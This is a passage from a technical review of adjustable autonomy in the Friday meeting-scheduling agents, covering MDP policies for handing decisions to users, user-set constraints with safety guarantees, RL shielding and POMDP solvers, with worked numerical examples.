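Suppose the user is at her desk when the agent asks and, as before, has a 0.3 chance of replying in each step. There is now a 0.4 chance that she will have left by step 1, which would lower her chance of replying to 0.05. At step 1, waiting for an absent user is worth −1.5 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 0.9 and deciding at once is worth 2, so the agent should decide. If she is still at her desk, waiting is worth 2.9, as before.

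| Plan | Value of asking at step 0 |
|---|---|
| Always decide at step 1 | 3.90 |
| Always wait until step 2 | 3.97 |
| Wait at step 1 only if she is still at her desk | 4.28 |

The last plan is the MDP's policy. No fixed time limit can match it, because the right limit depends on something the agent learns only after asking.

An agent could also respond to movement without an MDP by choosing a new strategy each time its user moved. That would produce the 4.28 in this example, but it can still go wrong because it assumes the user will stay where she is. Suppose she is out of the building at step 0, with a 0.05 chance of replying. If the agent assumes she will stay out, asking her is worth 1.9 and deciding immediately is worth 2, so it decides immediately.

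If she has a 50% chance of being back at her desk by step 1, asking now and waiting until then is worth −0.5 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 2.9 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.33. The agent should therefore ask now, then at step 1 keep waiting if she has come back and decide if she hasn't. The expected gain comes from the chance that she will return, which an agent can account for only if its model includes her movements.

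## How the computed policies behaved

### Seven months in one office

From June to December 2000, the Friday agents that followed MDP policies ran around the clock, usually five to ten at a time. They worked for ten users and occasionally for a guest. They monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others.

For most users, about half of all meetings were late or did not happen, including regular meetings that people cancelled because they were travelling. Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own and users made the rest, so it moved or cancelled at least a quarter of a typical user's meetings. Scerri and colleagues took this mix of agent and user decisions as a sign that Friday needed adjustable autonomy.

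We can't tell from these counts whether the postponements were right, because that depends on whether the user would have been late, and the researchers gave no figures on arrival times. Some users began coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and moved the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because Friday tracked their location and posted it on a web page.

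Members of the group sent each other very few emails about late meetings, because their Fridays passed on the news. They also stopped emailing to recruit speakers, and they used the web page of locations to find each other.

Friday did not repeat the four serious errors of the decision-tree version. According to Scerri and colleagues, its remaining mistakes were mostly about as minor as asking a user a few minutes too early. They said they could not easily tell whether its decisions were optimal, because users' feedback is subjective.

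There was no control condition, and the people who judged the mistakes were among the system's builders and users. Even a complete record of 700 meetings would not rule out rare serious errors, since a system that made one every 300 meetings on average would have about a 10% chance of getting through 700 without one. The better evidence is that several people relied on Friday every day, which they did only after the MDPs replaced the decision trees.

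### The model and the policy side by side

The researchers also checked whether Friday's policies matched the strategies that their equations favoured. They had already calculated expected utilities for six situations, combining two kinds of meeting with three user locations, and they recorded what the MDP did in each. The equations assume that the user stays where she is, so the comparison covers only cases in which she did not move. Three of the six situations are as follows.

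| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA | Strategy the MDP followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, active participant, already at the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive participant, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |

Apart from the postponements at the start, the MDP followed the strategy with the highest value in each row, although HA ties with A in the third. The same is true of the other three situations. As the equations had suggested, the MDP never used H, and all six of its strategies ended with Friday making the decision.

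However, ignoring the opening postponements is a large concession, because the MDP began with two in four of the six situations and, in the first row, used all three that Friday was allowed. Scerri and colleagues explained that Friday postponed to gain time and reduce its uncertainty, which their equations don't represent.

That makes sense for an active participant who may be on her way. It is harder to accept for the third row, where the user matters little to the meeting and, under the equations, adding one postponement loses about 7, nearly half the best strategy's value. The MDP's penalty for postponing depends partly on how much time is left, so an early postponement may have carried a much smaller penalty than in the equations, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

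The same people also estimated the quantities used in both calculations. The agreement is therefore evidence that the MDP implements the theory correctly, but not that the estimates of reply times or wait costs are accurate.

According to its logs, Friday used longer strategies in practice. The researchers counted the actions it took for each meeting, leaving out waits, and the number varied between meetings. These counts understate the length of the strategies, because Friday never reached the later steps if somebody had already decided.

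### Three lines of code for the auctions

In the auctions for a speaker's slot, each Friday bid with two numbers, one for whether its user was capable of giving the talk and one for whether the user was willing. The auctioneer agent closed five of the seven auctions itself. A person decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The auctions closed without waiting for all nine possible bidders, once after only four bids. In one auction, the agent chose a speaker whose Friday had rated him willing but not capable, because there was no better bid.

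The three lines of HA code that replaced the auction MDP assumed that the agent's decision quality grew in proportion to the number of bids. The table shows how much of the available time remained when each version closed the bidding in three past auctions.

| Bids received | Time left with the MDP | Time left with HA |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 8 | 29% | 23% |

The largest difference, six percentage points, is about six hours in a four-day auction. The times don't match exactly because the MDP reacted more to individual bids as they came in.

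The test covered only three auctions and compared only closing times. But the result supports using the theory to find out when an application doesn't need an MDP. The group still had to analyse the problem to know that HA was the right fixed strategy and would remain right from week to week.

### Random teams

Friday's office might have been unusual, so Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision makers and found the best strategy for each team. Every team included an agent that could decide instantly but less well than anybody else. They randomly chose the other members' reply rates and decision qualities, as well as the size of a postponement and the penalty for it. The wait cost rose exponentially in every team, but at different rates.

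The best strategy contained more than one transfer of control in about 70% of cases. When the wait cost rose very slowly, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there. When the cost rose quickly, the agent usually did best to give the best decision maker a brief chance to decide and then make the decision itself. Between these extremes, the best strategies varied much more in length and often included several transfers and several postponements.

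An example with invented numbers shows why the longer strategies appear in the middle. Suppose an expert's decision is worth 10, a colleague's 7 and the agent's 2. The expert takes an hour to reply on average and the colleague ten minutes. The deadline is three hours away and nobody can move it. The wait cost has the form w·exp(wt), as in the slow replier's example, with t in minutes.

| w | Best strategy |
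|---|---|
| 0.02 | Ask the expert and leave the decision with her |
| 0.05 | Give the expert 50 minutes and the colleague the next 56, then decide |
| 0.3 | Give the colleague 6 minutes, then decide |
| 0.8 | Decide immediately |

At w = 0.02, the team loses less than 1 over three hours, so the agent can wait for the best answer. At w = 0.05, it can wait at first, but a quick answer becomes more important than the best one as the loss grows. At w = 0.3, the expert has only a 9% chance of replying in the six minutes available, so the agent does better by asking the colleague.

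The 70% figure depends on how the researchers drew their random numbers. A sample with more teams whose wait costs were near zero would have produced more one-step strategies. The pattern across wait costs is more informative than the percentage, and it agrees with the equations.

### When Friday asks

The next tests varied one weight at a time in the meeting MDP's reward function. For each value, the researchers computed a new policy and counted the states in which Friday would ask the user, postpone the meeting, announce that she would attend, or announce that she wouldn't. The counts don't show how often users would see each action, because a state that Friday never reaches counts as much as one it reaches every day.

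As the penalty for postponing rose, Friday asked its user in more states at first and then in fewer. The same happened when the researchers raised the penalty for keeping teammates waiting. Scerri and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported this effect before.

Suppose a meeting is about to start, and the user is equally likely to be on time or 15 minutes late. Friday can leave the meeting as it is, postpone it by 15 minutes, or ask her and then choose the better of the two. Asking adds 0.2 to the loss for the interruption and keeps the others waiting for two minutes. The table gives the expected loss from each choice, using invented numbers.

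| Penalty for postponing | Cost of each minute the team waits | Leave it | Postpone | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Postpone |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | Ask |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | Leave it |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.15 | Leave it |
| 3 | 1 | 7.5 | 3 | 3.7 | Postpone |

In the first three rows only the penalty for postponing changes. When it is 1, Friday can postpone without asking, because an unnecessary postponement does little harm. When it is 5, the penalty is so high that Friday would seldom gain much by postponing, even when the user is late. In both cases the user's answer would reduce the average loss by only 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking. When the penalty for postponing is 3, postponing and leaving the meeting alone are equally bad, so the user's answer reduces the average loss by 1.5.

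The low end of the other range works in a similar way. If a minute of the team's time is valued at only 0.1, Friday should leave the meeting unchanged whether she is late or not, so her answer is worth nothing. At the high end, where a minute is valued at 1, her answer would save 1.5, as much as in the middle, but the team would lose 2 while waiting for it. Friday therefore acts alone even though its own decision is poor. Scerri and colleagues gave the same explanation for their result.

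As with Horvitz's LookOut, a question is most useful when the program's options are nearly equal and the wrong one would do real harm.

The other counts mostly changed as the researchers had expected. With a higher penalty for postponing, Friday postponed in fewer states and announced the user's absence in more. With a higher penalty for making teammates wait, it postponed in more states, but only where it had already postponed the meeting twice. A third postponement was normally not worth its penalty, but it became worthwhile when the penalty for waiting in the meeting room was high enough.

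The policy changed more when the researchers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. If the others can achieve little without her, announcing that she will attend is worth much more, and the quality of Friday's own decisions also changes.

The group had set these three weights at 2, 1 and 0.25 for the system in daily use. Small changes around each value made little difference to the policy, so slightly wrong estimates would have done Friday's users little harm. At other values, small changes sometimes altered the policy a great deal, so a designer with a different application could not assume the same stability. The tests varied only one weight at a time, so they don't show what would happen if several estimates were wrong together.

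The researchers also varied the user's average reply time and the penalty for contacting her. Friday asked her in more states when replies were quick or the penalty was low. With a low enough penalty, it asked in some states even when it expected a slow reply, but it never asked if replies were slow enough.

The number of states in which Friday asked stayed nearly level as reply times grew, dropped over a fairly narrow range, and then levelled off again. The example shows how such a drop can happen. In the second row of the table, the user's answer saves 1.5, so Friday should ask as long as the interruption and the wait together cost less than that. It can wait up to 3.25 minutes if the interruption costs 0.2, but only 2.25 minutes if it costs 0.6. The difference in quality between Friday's decisions and the user's was similar in many states, so many states reached their limit at about the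 same reply time.

A designer therefore needs an accurate estimate of reply times mainly when the true value is close to the drop. Friday's users took 12 times as long to reply on a handheld computer as at a desk, which is another reason for Friday to track its user's location.

### The neglected robots

Scerri and colleagues compared their equations with the neglect curves in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001), which relate a robot's effectiveness to how long its operator has ignored it. A robot under direct control does very well while the operator attends to it and fails soon after she stops. A fully autonomous robot never does that well, but neglect doesn't affect it. A robot that follows waypoints keeps working until it runs out of them. One that the operator directs towards a region of interest is less effective at its best than the waypoint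 robot, but loses less through neglect.

The two extreme curves follow almost automatically from the equations, because direct driving (H) depends on the human's replies and full autonomy (A) doesn't. The two middle curves depend on the values the researchers chose. The neglect curves lack the numbers needed for more than a qualitative match.

Scerri and colleagues labelled the curves from Goodrich and colleagues as experimental results. In the version of the Goodrich paper on Brigham Young University's website, however, the curves are sketches of how the group expected each kind of control to perform, and the experiments are still being planned. In the first experiment, an operator would drive a robot around the top floor of the group's building while repeatedly subtracting seven, starting from 3,653. The amount of arithmetic she completed would measure how much she neglected the robot.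 This test was meant to compare two kinds of direct control, so it would not have covered all four curves.

If the curves were sketches, their agreement with the equations shows that the two groups expected neglect to have similar effects, but it does not test the equations against the performance of real robots.

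## Limits that users place on the policy

Friday's designers had average reply times and rough estimates of decision quality, but each user knew her own habits better than they did. Once the system was running, Scerri and colleagues found that users sometimes wanted to influence when Friday handed them a decision. For instance, a user might know that she always answers if she is in her office when a meeting is about to start.

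In principle, a user could have given the designers her reply rate and the value of her decisions, but Scerri and colleagues thought that few users could express what they knew as reward functions and transition probabilities. The agent Friday could also have learned about her by observation, but that might have taken a very large number of interactions, and Friday would have been acting without the information she had all that time. The researchers therefore let users state rules about what Friday must or must not do.

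Cesta, Collia and D'Aloisi had already given users tools for constraining their meeting-scheduling agents in 1998. Unlike those agents, Friday worked out for itself when to hand over a decision, and users' rules limited the policies it could choose from.

### Four kinds of constraint

A user entered a constraint on screen by choosing values for features of the state, such as the meeting time or her location. She could combine several features and use comparisons such as "not equal to" or "greater than". Each of the four kinds of constraint sets the probability of some event under Friday's policy to zero or one.

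| Constraint | What the policy must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Friday reaches the state with probability 0 | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | Friday reaches the state and takes the action there with probability 0 | Doing anything except asking the user, five minutes before the meeting |
| Required state | Friday eventually reaches the state with probability 1 | The other attendees know whether the user is coming |
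| Required action | Friday eventually reaches the state and takes the action there with probability 1 | Asking the user while the meeting is still at its original time |

Some of Friday's users did forbid it to move meetings to lunchtime, which ruled out any postponement ending at 12:00. The five-minute rule comes from the researchers' picture of the tool, where it applied only if the attendees had already been told about the user's attendance. The last two examples are invented.

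If a user forbids every action except asking in a state, the user is in effect ordering Friday to transfer control there. This rules out every strategy in which Friday decides alone at that point.

A large finite penalty would not guarantee the same result, because Friday would weigh it against possible gains. If a noon meeting carried a penalty of 20, Friday would still accept a 10% chance of one for any gain above 2. The infinite penalty on a fourth postponement in the meeting MDP works as a prohibition, but the designers chose it and applied it to everyone.

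### Three values for each state

Ordinary value iteration gives each state one number, its expected utility. Scerri and colleagues' version gives it three values, ⟨F, N, U⟩:

- F is true if there is any chance of breaking a prohibition from this state onwards.
- N is the set of requirements that Friday is certain to meet.
- U is the expected utility, calculated as before.

For each action, the algorithm computes F and N from the possible next states, which are those with a probability above zero in the model. F is true if the state or the action breaks a prohibition, or if F is true for any possible next state. N contains the requirements that the state or the action meets, and those that are in N for every possible next state.

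The algorithm then ranks any action with F false above any action with F true. If two actions have the same F, the action that meets every requirement the other meets, and at least one more, ranks higher. The algorithm compares expected utility only when F and N are both the same.

Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30, and the user has forbidden meetings at noon and required Friday to ask her at some point. Friday has three options. It can announce that she will attend, which is worth 4. It can ask her now, which is worth 3 because the others have to wait for her reply. It can also postpone the meeting to 11:45, which subtracts 1, and ask her then. A meeting at 11:45 is worth 7, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a colleague's Friday will postpone it again to noon, when it would be worth 1.

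The three states are the meeting at 11:30, at 11:45 and at noon. Before the algorithm looks ahead, F is true only for noon. After one round it is also true for 11:45, because Friday can't rule out that the colleague will postpone the meeting. After two rounds, postponing from 11:30 counts as breaking the prohibition, but F stays false for 11:30 itself because Friday has other actions available then.

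The 11:45 state has an expected utility of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, so postponing is worth 5.4. The options at 11:30 are then:

| Action at 11:30 | Could break the prohibition (F) | Meets the requirement (N) | Expected utility (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone to 11:45 | Yes | Yes | 5.4 |
| Announce that she will attend | No | No | 4 |
| Ask her now | No | Yes | 3 |

On expected utility alone, Friday would postpone. The prohibition removes that option, and the requirement then removes the announcement, so Friday asks her now.

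In the model, the two constraints lower the expected utility from 5.4 to 3. Constraints can never raise it, because they only remove options, but they help when the model is wrong about something the user knows. If the user has to collect a child at noon, and a noon meeting is really worth −30, postponing is worth only 2.3 and she was right to forbid it.

The constraints add little computation, and the extra work in each round grows in proportion to their number. Because the algorithm compares utility last, it can also determine F and N first, discard the actions that violate a constraint, and run ordinary value iteration on the rest.

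### What the theorems guarantee

Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if and only if F is false in its starting state. They also proved that the agent will meet every requirement with probability one if and only if N contains all of them in that state.

The proof for prohibitions sorts the states by the smallest number of steps in which the agent could break a prohibition. F starts out true in states where a prohibition is broken immediately. It then becomes true in states one step away from those, then in states two steps away, and so on. F stays false in any state from which the agent can never break a prohibition, because no step from there reaches a state where F is true.

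The theorem about requirements needs a qualification. Suppose the user requires Friday to reach a state in which she has replied, and Friday can ask her repeatedly, with a 0.3 chance of a reply each time. The probability that she has replied approaches 1 as Friday keeps asking, but no number of attempts makes a reply certain. Scerri and colleagues decided that a loop like this fails the requirement, and the algorithm treats it as a failure.

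Both theorems apply only to the model. If the designers leave the colleague's Friday out of the 11:30 example, F is false at 11:45, and postponing is worth 6 and meets the requirement. Friday therefore postpones, and the meeting ends up at noon one time in ten. The real system may have had this gap, because Scerri and colleagues left other agents' plans out of their calculations. A user's ban on noon meetings might not have stopped another user's Friday from moving a shared meeting to noon.

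The guarantee is much less sensitive to the sizes of the probabilities. F is the same whether the colleague's Friday intervenes half the time or once in a thousand meetings. If a designer assumes that users reply in five minutes when they take an hour, the policy will be worse, but the prohibitions will still hold. The prohibitions fail when something happens that the model treats as impossible, or when Friday misidentifies its current state. For example, a rule that applies only when the user is in her office has no effect if Friday wrongly classifies her as out.

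The rules are also very strict because they ignore how large the probabilities are. If a user forbids the state in which a meeting starts without her, F will be true for nearly every action, since there is almost always some chance that she will be late. F then no longer distinguishes between the actions, and the algorithm relies on N and U. Friday might choose an action that is certain to break the prohibition over one with a 1% chance of breaking it, because the first has a slightly higher expected utility. Scerri and colleagues treated all violations as equally bad, so the algorithm does not track how likely each one is.

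### When the rules conflict

Suppose a user requires Friday to tell the other attendees whether she is coming, and also forbids it to tell them anything until she has replied. If she doesn't reply, Friday can't obey both rules. Because F comes before N, Friday obeys the prohibition and leaves the requirement unmet. Scerri and colleagues noted that a designer could reverse the order. Friday can also warn the user of the conflict before it acts, because the requirement will be missing from N in the starting state.

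The published ordering doesn't determine which requirement Friday should meet when it can meet either of two but not both, because neither set of met requirements contains the other.

Ranking prohibitions above expected utility matters more in a team, because the expected utility includes the time of everyone in the meeting, and one person's rule therefore outranks any loss to her colleagues. The constraints let a user correct the designers' mistakes about her, but they also let her make the agent wait indefinitely, as the first version of the Friday agent did.

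### Ten constraints from one office

To measure the effect of the constraints, Scerri and colleagues combined those of all of Friday's users, which gave ten distinct constraints. They added these one at a time to a meeting MDP with 2,760 states and to three larger versions, with up to 4,400 states, that divided time more finely. They averaged the results over five orders of adding the constraints and timed each order five times.

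The ten constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 states in the original MDP. In the remaining states, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The number of possible strategies fell to about the square root of its original value.

Spreading the constraints through the states cut the time to compute a policy by 28% on the original MDP and 53% on the largest. This step takes some time itself, but value iteration on the smaller problem saved far more.

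A single user would have seen smaller savings, because no user supplied as many as ten constraints. Even with all ten, a very large number of strategies remained, so Friday still needed the MDP to choose among them. The experiment measured the size of the problem and the time needed to solve it, but not whether the constraints led to better decisions about meetings.

### Asimov's law and later shields

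*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) introduced the four kinds of constraint and the algorithm a year before the journal article. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Pynadath and Tambe argued that people who deal with agents want safety guarantees that may go beyond what the agents would choose by their own calculations.

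The paper was a reply to *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, in which Weld and Etzioni (1994) warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way of making them safe. One of their examples was a program that is told to free disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They proposed "dont-disturb" constraints, which override the user's instructions, and "restore" constraints, which require the agent to clean up after itself unless this conflicts with those instructions.

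Weld and Etzioni's planner checks the effects of each action against the constraints before adding it to a plan. If deleting a file would violate a constraint, the planner can add a step that copies the file to tape first, or look for another plan. If there is no safe plan, the agent refuses the order. A dont-disturb constraint bars only new violations, so the agent doesn't have to repair earlier damage. As a result, these constraints can never conflict with one another, whereas Friday's prohibitions and requirements can.

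Weld and Etzioni chose constraints partly to avoid utility functions, which may force an agent to examine every plan to find the best one. They also assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds for an agent waiting for a reply. Pynadath and Tambe combined constraints with a reward function and allowed for uncertain outcomes.

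Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, now use shields to give similar guarantees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach. A shield uses a model to identify the safe actions in each state and blocks the others, while the agent learns which of the safe actions work best. Friday's algorithm also blocks some actions and chooses the best of the rest, but it uses value iteration instead of learning.

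Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most shields assume known transition probabilities, which designers seldom have. Their shield uses a set of possible probabilities instead. A policy counts as safe if it obeys a rule with at least a chosen probability, even in the worst case in the set. They proved that the shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen, which can express prohibitions and requirements like Friday's.

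In the 11:30 example, a user who accepts up to a 10% chance of a noon meeting would let Friday postpone to 11:45 if the chance that the colleague's Friday intervenes is known to be 10%. If the designer knows only that this chance is between 5% and 20%, the shield would assume the worst case, 20%, and block the postponement.

A designer who never thought of the colleague's Friday would still set the chance to exactly zero, and the worst case would leave it out too. Data can help. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined their shield with methods that estimate the transition probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a learned MDP.

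## When the user's situation is hidden

An agent can follow an MDP policy only if it knows which state it is in. Friday could read the clock and count its own postponements, but it often had to guess where its user was, and it couldn't see whether she was busy or had read its question. An assistant that helps several people finish a project similarly has to guess at their progress.

In *Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains*, a doctoral thesis that Tambe supervised, Varakantham (2007) criticised earlier work on assistants for using MDPs, which ignore uncertainty about the user's situation. Ignoring it either makes the agent perform worse or forces its designers to assume that it can observe more than it can.

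### Beliefs in place of states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden. It adds a set of observations and the probability O(s′, a, o) that the agent observes o after action a leads to state s′.

The agent keeps a belief state, which is a list of its current probabilities for the hidden states. After taking action a and observing o, it replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′:

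b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum gives the chance of each new state before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to the states in which that observation was likely. Dividing by the overall chance of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief state contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so the agent doesn't have to remember the history. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and its policy gives an action for every belief.

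### Silence as evidence

Suppose the user is either at her desk, where she has a 0.6 chance of replying in each step, or away, where the chance is 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the five-minute reply chances of Friday's users at a desk and on a handheld computer. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each place, so the chance of a reply in the first step is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

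The agent asks, and she doesn't reply. Silence has a probability of 0.4 if she is at her desk and 0.9 if she is away. The chance that she is at her desk is now

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 0.65 = 0.31

and the chance of a reply in the next step is 0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.1 = 0.25. The table continues the calculation. In the last column, the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2, so a reply gains 8.

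| Steps without a reply | Chance that she is at her desk | Chance of a reply in the next step | Expected gain from waiting one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

Suppose each step of waiting reduces the team's reward by 1.7. An agent that treats the chance of a reply as a constant 0.35 expects to gain 2.8 from every further step before subtracting the 1.7, so it never takes the decision back. It expects to wait 2.9 steps on average and values its plan at 10 − 2.9 × 1.7 = 5.1. But because a user who is away takes ten steps on average to reply, the true average wait is 5.8 steps and the plan is worth only 0.1, much less than deciding immediately.

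An agent that updates its belief waits for two steps and then decides, because a third step would gain 1.5 and cost 1.7. This plan is worth 3.3. The agent needs a time limit even though the costs are steady, unlike an agent facing a constant chance of a reply.

The agent also does worse if it assumes the most likely state is the true one. After one unanswered step, it would conclude that the user is away and make the decision itself, which is worth 3.1.

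The example assumes that the user stays where she is. If she has a 0.2 chance of moving to the other place in each step, earlier silence is weaker evidence of where she is now. The chance of a reply then levels off at about 0.25 instead of continuing to fall, and the agent should keep waiting. This supports Scerri and colleagues' use of a constant reply rate for people who move around, but the approximation is poor for a user who has gone home for the day.

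### Why the best policy is expensive to find

Let p be the chance that the user is at her desk. The value of any fixed plan, plotted against p, is a straight line, like the lines for the options in Horvitz's graph.

| Plan | Value if she is at her desk | Value if she is away | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 2 | 2 | below 0.23 |
| Ask, wait one step, then decide | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
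| Ask, wait two steps, then decide | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Ask, wait three steps, then decide | 6.8 | −0.4 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

Still longer plans are best when p is above 0.77. An exact algorithm keeps every plan whose line is the highest somewhere and discards the rest. It discards waiting one step without asking, which is worth 0.3 for every p and is never the best plan. The algorithm tests each plan by solving a linear program to look for a belief at which that plan is worth more than all the others.

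There are usually far too many plans to test. In general, a plan needs a separate follow-up plan for each possible observation. With three actions and five possible observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 729 two-step plans and about 618 trillion three-step plans. Discarding plans after each stage helps a great deal, but the remaining plans still combine into many new ones. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every case.

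### Meetings and shared tasks

Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005), in *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, looked for ways to make POMDPs practical for assistants that reschedule meetings and allocate tasks. In the meeting problem, the main thing hidden from the assistant is the user's location. In one of Varakantham's examples, the user is driving to a meeting, and the assistant can ask her for information, delay the meeting or cancel it.

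In the task problem, a group of people has to finish several dependent tasks by a deadline, such as the parts of a research paper. Each person's agent monitors progress and can give a task to somebody else. Varakantham's small version of the problem looks like this:

- **States.** A task is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% complete, and there are five decision points before the deadline. Progress is irregular, since a user may do two units of work in one step or none.
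- **Actions.** The agent can wait, ask the user how far she has got, or reallocate the task.
- **Observations.** The agent gets a reading of the task's progress, which may be one level too high. If it asks and the user replies, it learns the exact figure.
- **Rewards.** Asking has a cost because it disturbs the user. Users can also forbid an action in a particular state, which gives it a reward of minus infinity.

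The agent may also be unsure whether the other people who could do the task are free. It has to plan ahead because some people do most of their work just before the deadline. If it looked only at current progress, it would take tasks away from them too soon.

### Planning only for beliefs that can arise

Exact algorithms compute plans for every possible belief, including beliefs the agent could never hold. Varakantham and his colleagues developed three techniques to avoid this, called dynamic states, dynamic observations and dynamic beliefs.

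Dynamic states leave out situations that can't occur yet. Suppose a task starts at 0% or 25% complete and can advance by at most one level per step. It can't be more than 50% complete at the second decision point or finished at the third. The agent therefore needs probabilities for two, three and four levels of progress at the first three decision points, and for five levels after that. It never needs a belief over all 25 combinations of progress and time.

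Dynamic observations leave out readings that can't occur. By the second decision point, progress is at most 50% and a reading is at most one level too high, so the agent can't get a reading of 100%. If ten plans could follow each reading, each action has 100,000 combinations of plans with five readings and 10,000 with four.

Dynamic beliefs limit how probable each state can be. In the silence example, suppose p is at most 0.5 at the start. After one unanswered step, p is at most 0.31. Waiting for two more steps is best only when p is above 0.40, so the algorithm can then discard this plan and all longer ones.

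To find these limits, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest probability that the update rule could give each state, for every action and observation. Varakantham used Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for optimising under constraints, and showed that the calculation takes polynomial time. The algorithm then adds the limits to the linear programs that test the plans.

These techniques don't make the policy worse as long as the agent's starting belief lies within the range the designer assumed. In 2005, Varakantham and colleagues added them to two of the fastest exact algorithms and reported that the algorithms ran at least ten times faster.

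### Trading accuracy for speed

Larger task problems still took too long to solve. Varakantham's thesis reports tests on ten of them, each with a limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours). Neither exact algorithm finished any of them, and adding the belief techniques alone was not enough. Speed matters because an agent may have to compute a new policy each time somebody takes on a task.

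Varakantham, Maheswaran and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Efficient Computation of Quality Bounded Solutions in POMDPs*, added two techniques. The first, expected value approximation (EVA), also discards plans that are only slightly useful. A designer chooses a small number ε, and the algorithm drops a plan if the best of the plans it keeps is never worse by more than ε. In the silence example, waiting one step is never more than 0.23 better than the better of deciding now and waiting two steps, so the algorithm could drop it with ε = 0.25.

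The losses add up because the algorithm discards plans several times at each step. Varakantham and colleagues proved that the total loss is at most 2ε × the number of observations × the number of steps. With five observations and five steps, the bound is 50ε, so a designer who will accept a total loss of 1 can set ε to 0.02.

The second technique, dynamic disjunctive beliefs, calculates a separate range of possible beliefs for each combination of action and observation, whereas the older method merged these into one range. In Varakantham's illustration, the merged range for a probability runs from 0.2 to 0.8, although the agent's belief can only be between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8. An algorithm without limits would keep six plans, the merged range reduces this to four, and the separate ranges reduce it to two. With separate ranges, the algorithm has to solve more linear programs,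 but each one covers a smaller range.

Together, the two new techniques solved each task problem in less than 100 seconds. On one problem, the combination was 67 times faster than EVA with dynamic states alone.

The main alternative was point-based value iteration (PBVI), which plans for a sample of beliefs and uses the results for the beliefs in between. PBVI also has an error bound, but it is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If a user forbids even one action, the lowest reward is minus infinity and the bound is useless. EVA's bound doesn't depend on the rewards, so it still holds when users forbid actions, as Friday's users did.

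Even without prohibitions, calculating PBVI's bound for Hallway2, a standard robot-navigation problem, took 143 seconds, about a quarter of the time PBVI needed to find the policy.

The method with the better guarantee does not always find the better policy. Varakantham and colleagues compared the two methods on five benchmark problems, the largest of which had 216 states. When both had to meet the same error bound, PBVI found the better policy on three problems, EVA on one, and they tied on the other. But EVA was faster, and given the same amount of time, it did at least as well as PBVI on all five. They acknowledged that a newer point-based method was faster than PBVI, but did not test EVA against it.

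### Solvers since then

Point-based methods became the more common approach. According to *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*, PBVI could handle about 1,000 states, around ten times as many as the usual test problems had. *SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) narrowed the focus from all reachable beliefs to those an agent could reach while acting optimally. In the silence example, an agent reaches p = 0.08 only after waiting three steps. The best policy stops waiting after two, so a solver doesn't need to work out what to do at 0.08.

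By 2025 and 2026, solvers could find good policies for much larger problems, and researchers were working on how to prove that a policy is close to the best one. A quick way to get an upper limit on the value of any policy is to suppose that the agent can see the hidden state. In the silence example, the agent would then wait as long as necessary if the user was at her desk, which is worth 7.2, and decide at once if she was away, which is worth 2, for an average of 4.6. The policy that waits two steps is worth 3.3, so it can't be more than 1.3 below the best policy. It is the best policy, so the limit is loose. Newer methods find tighter limits with a reasonable amount of computation.

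The same 1.3 is the most that Friday could gain from a perfect location sensor in this example.

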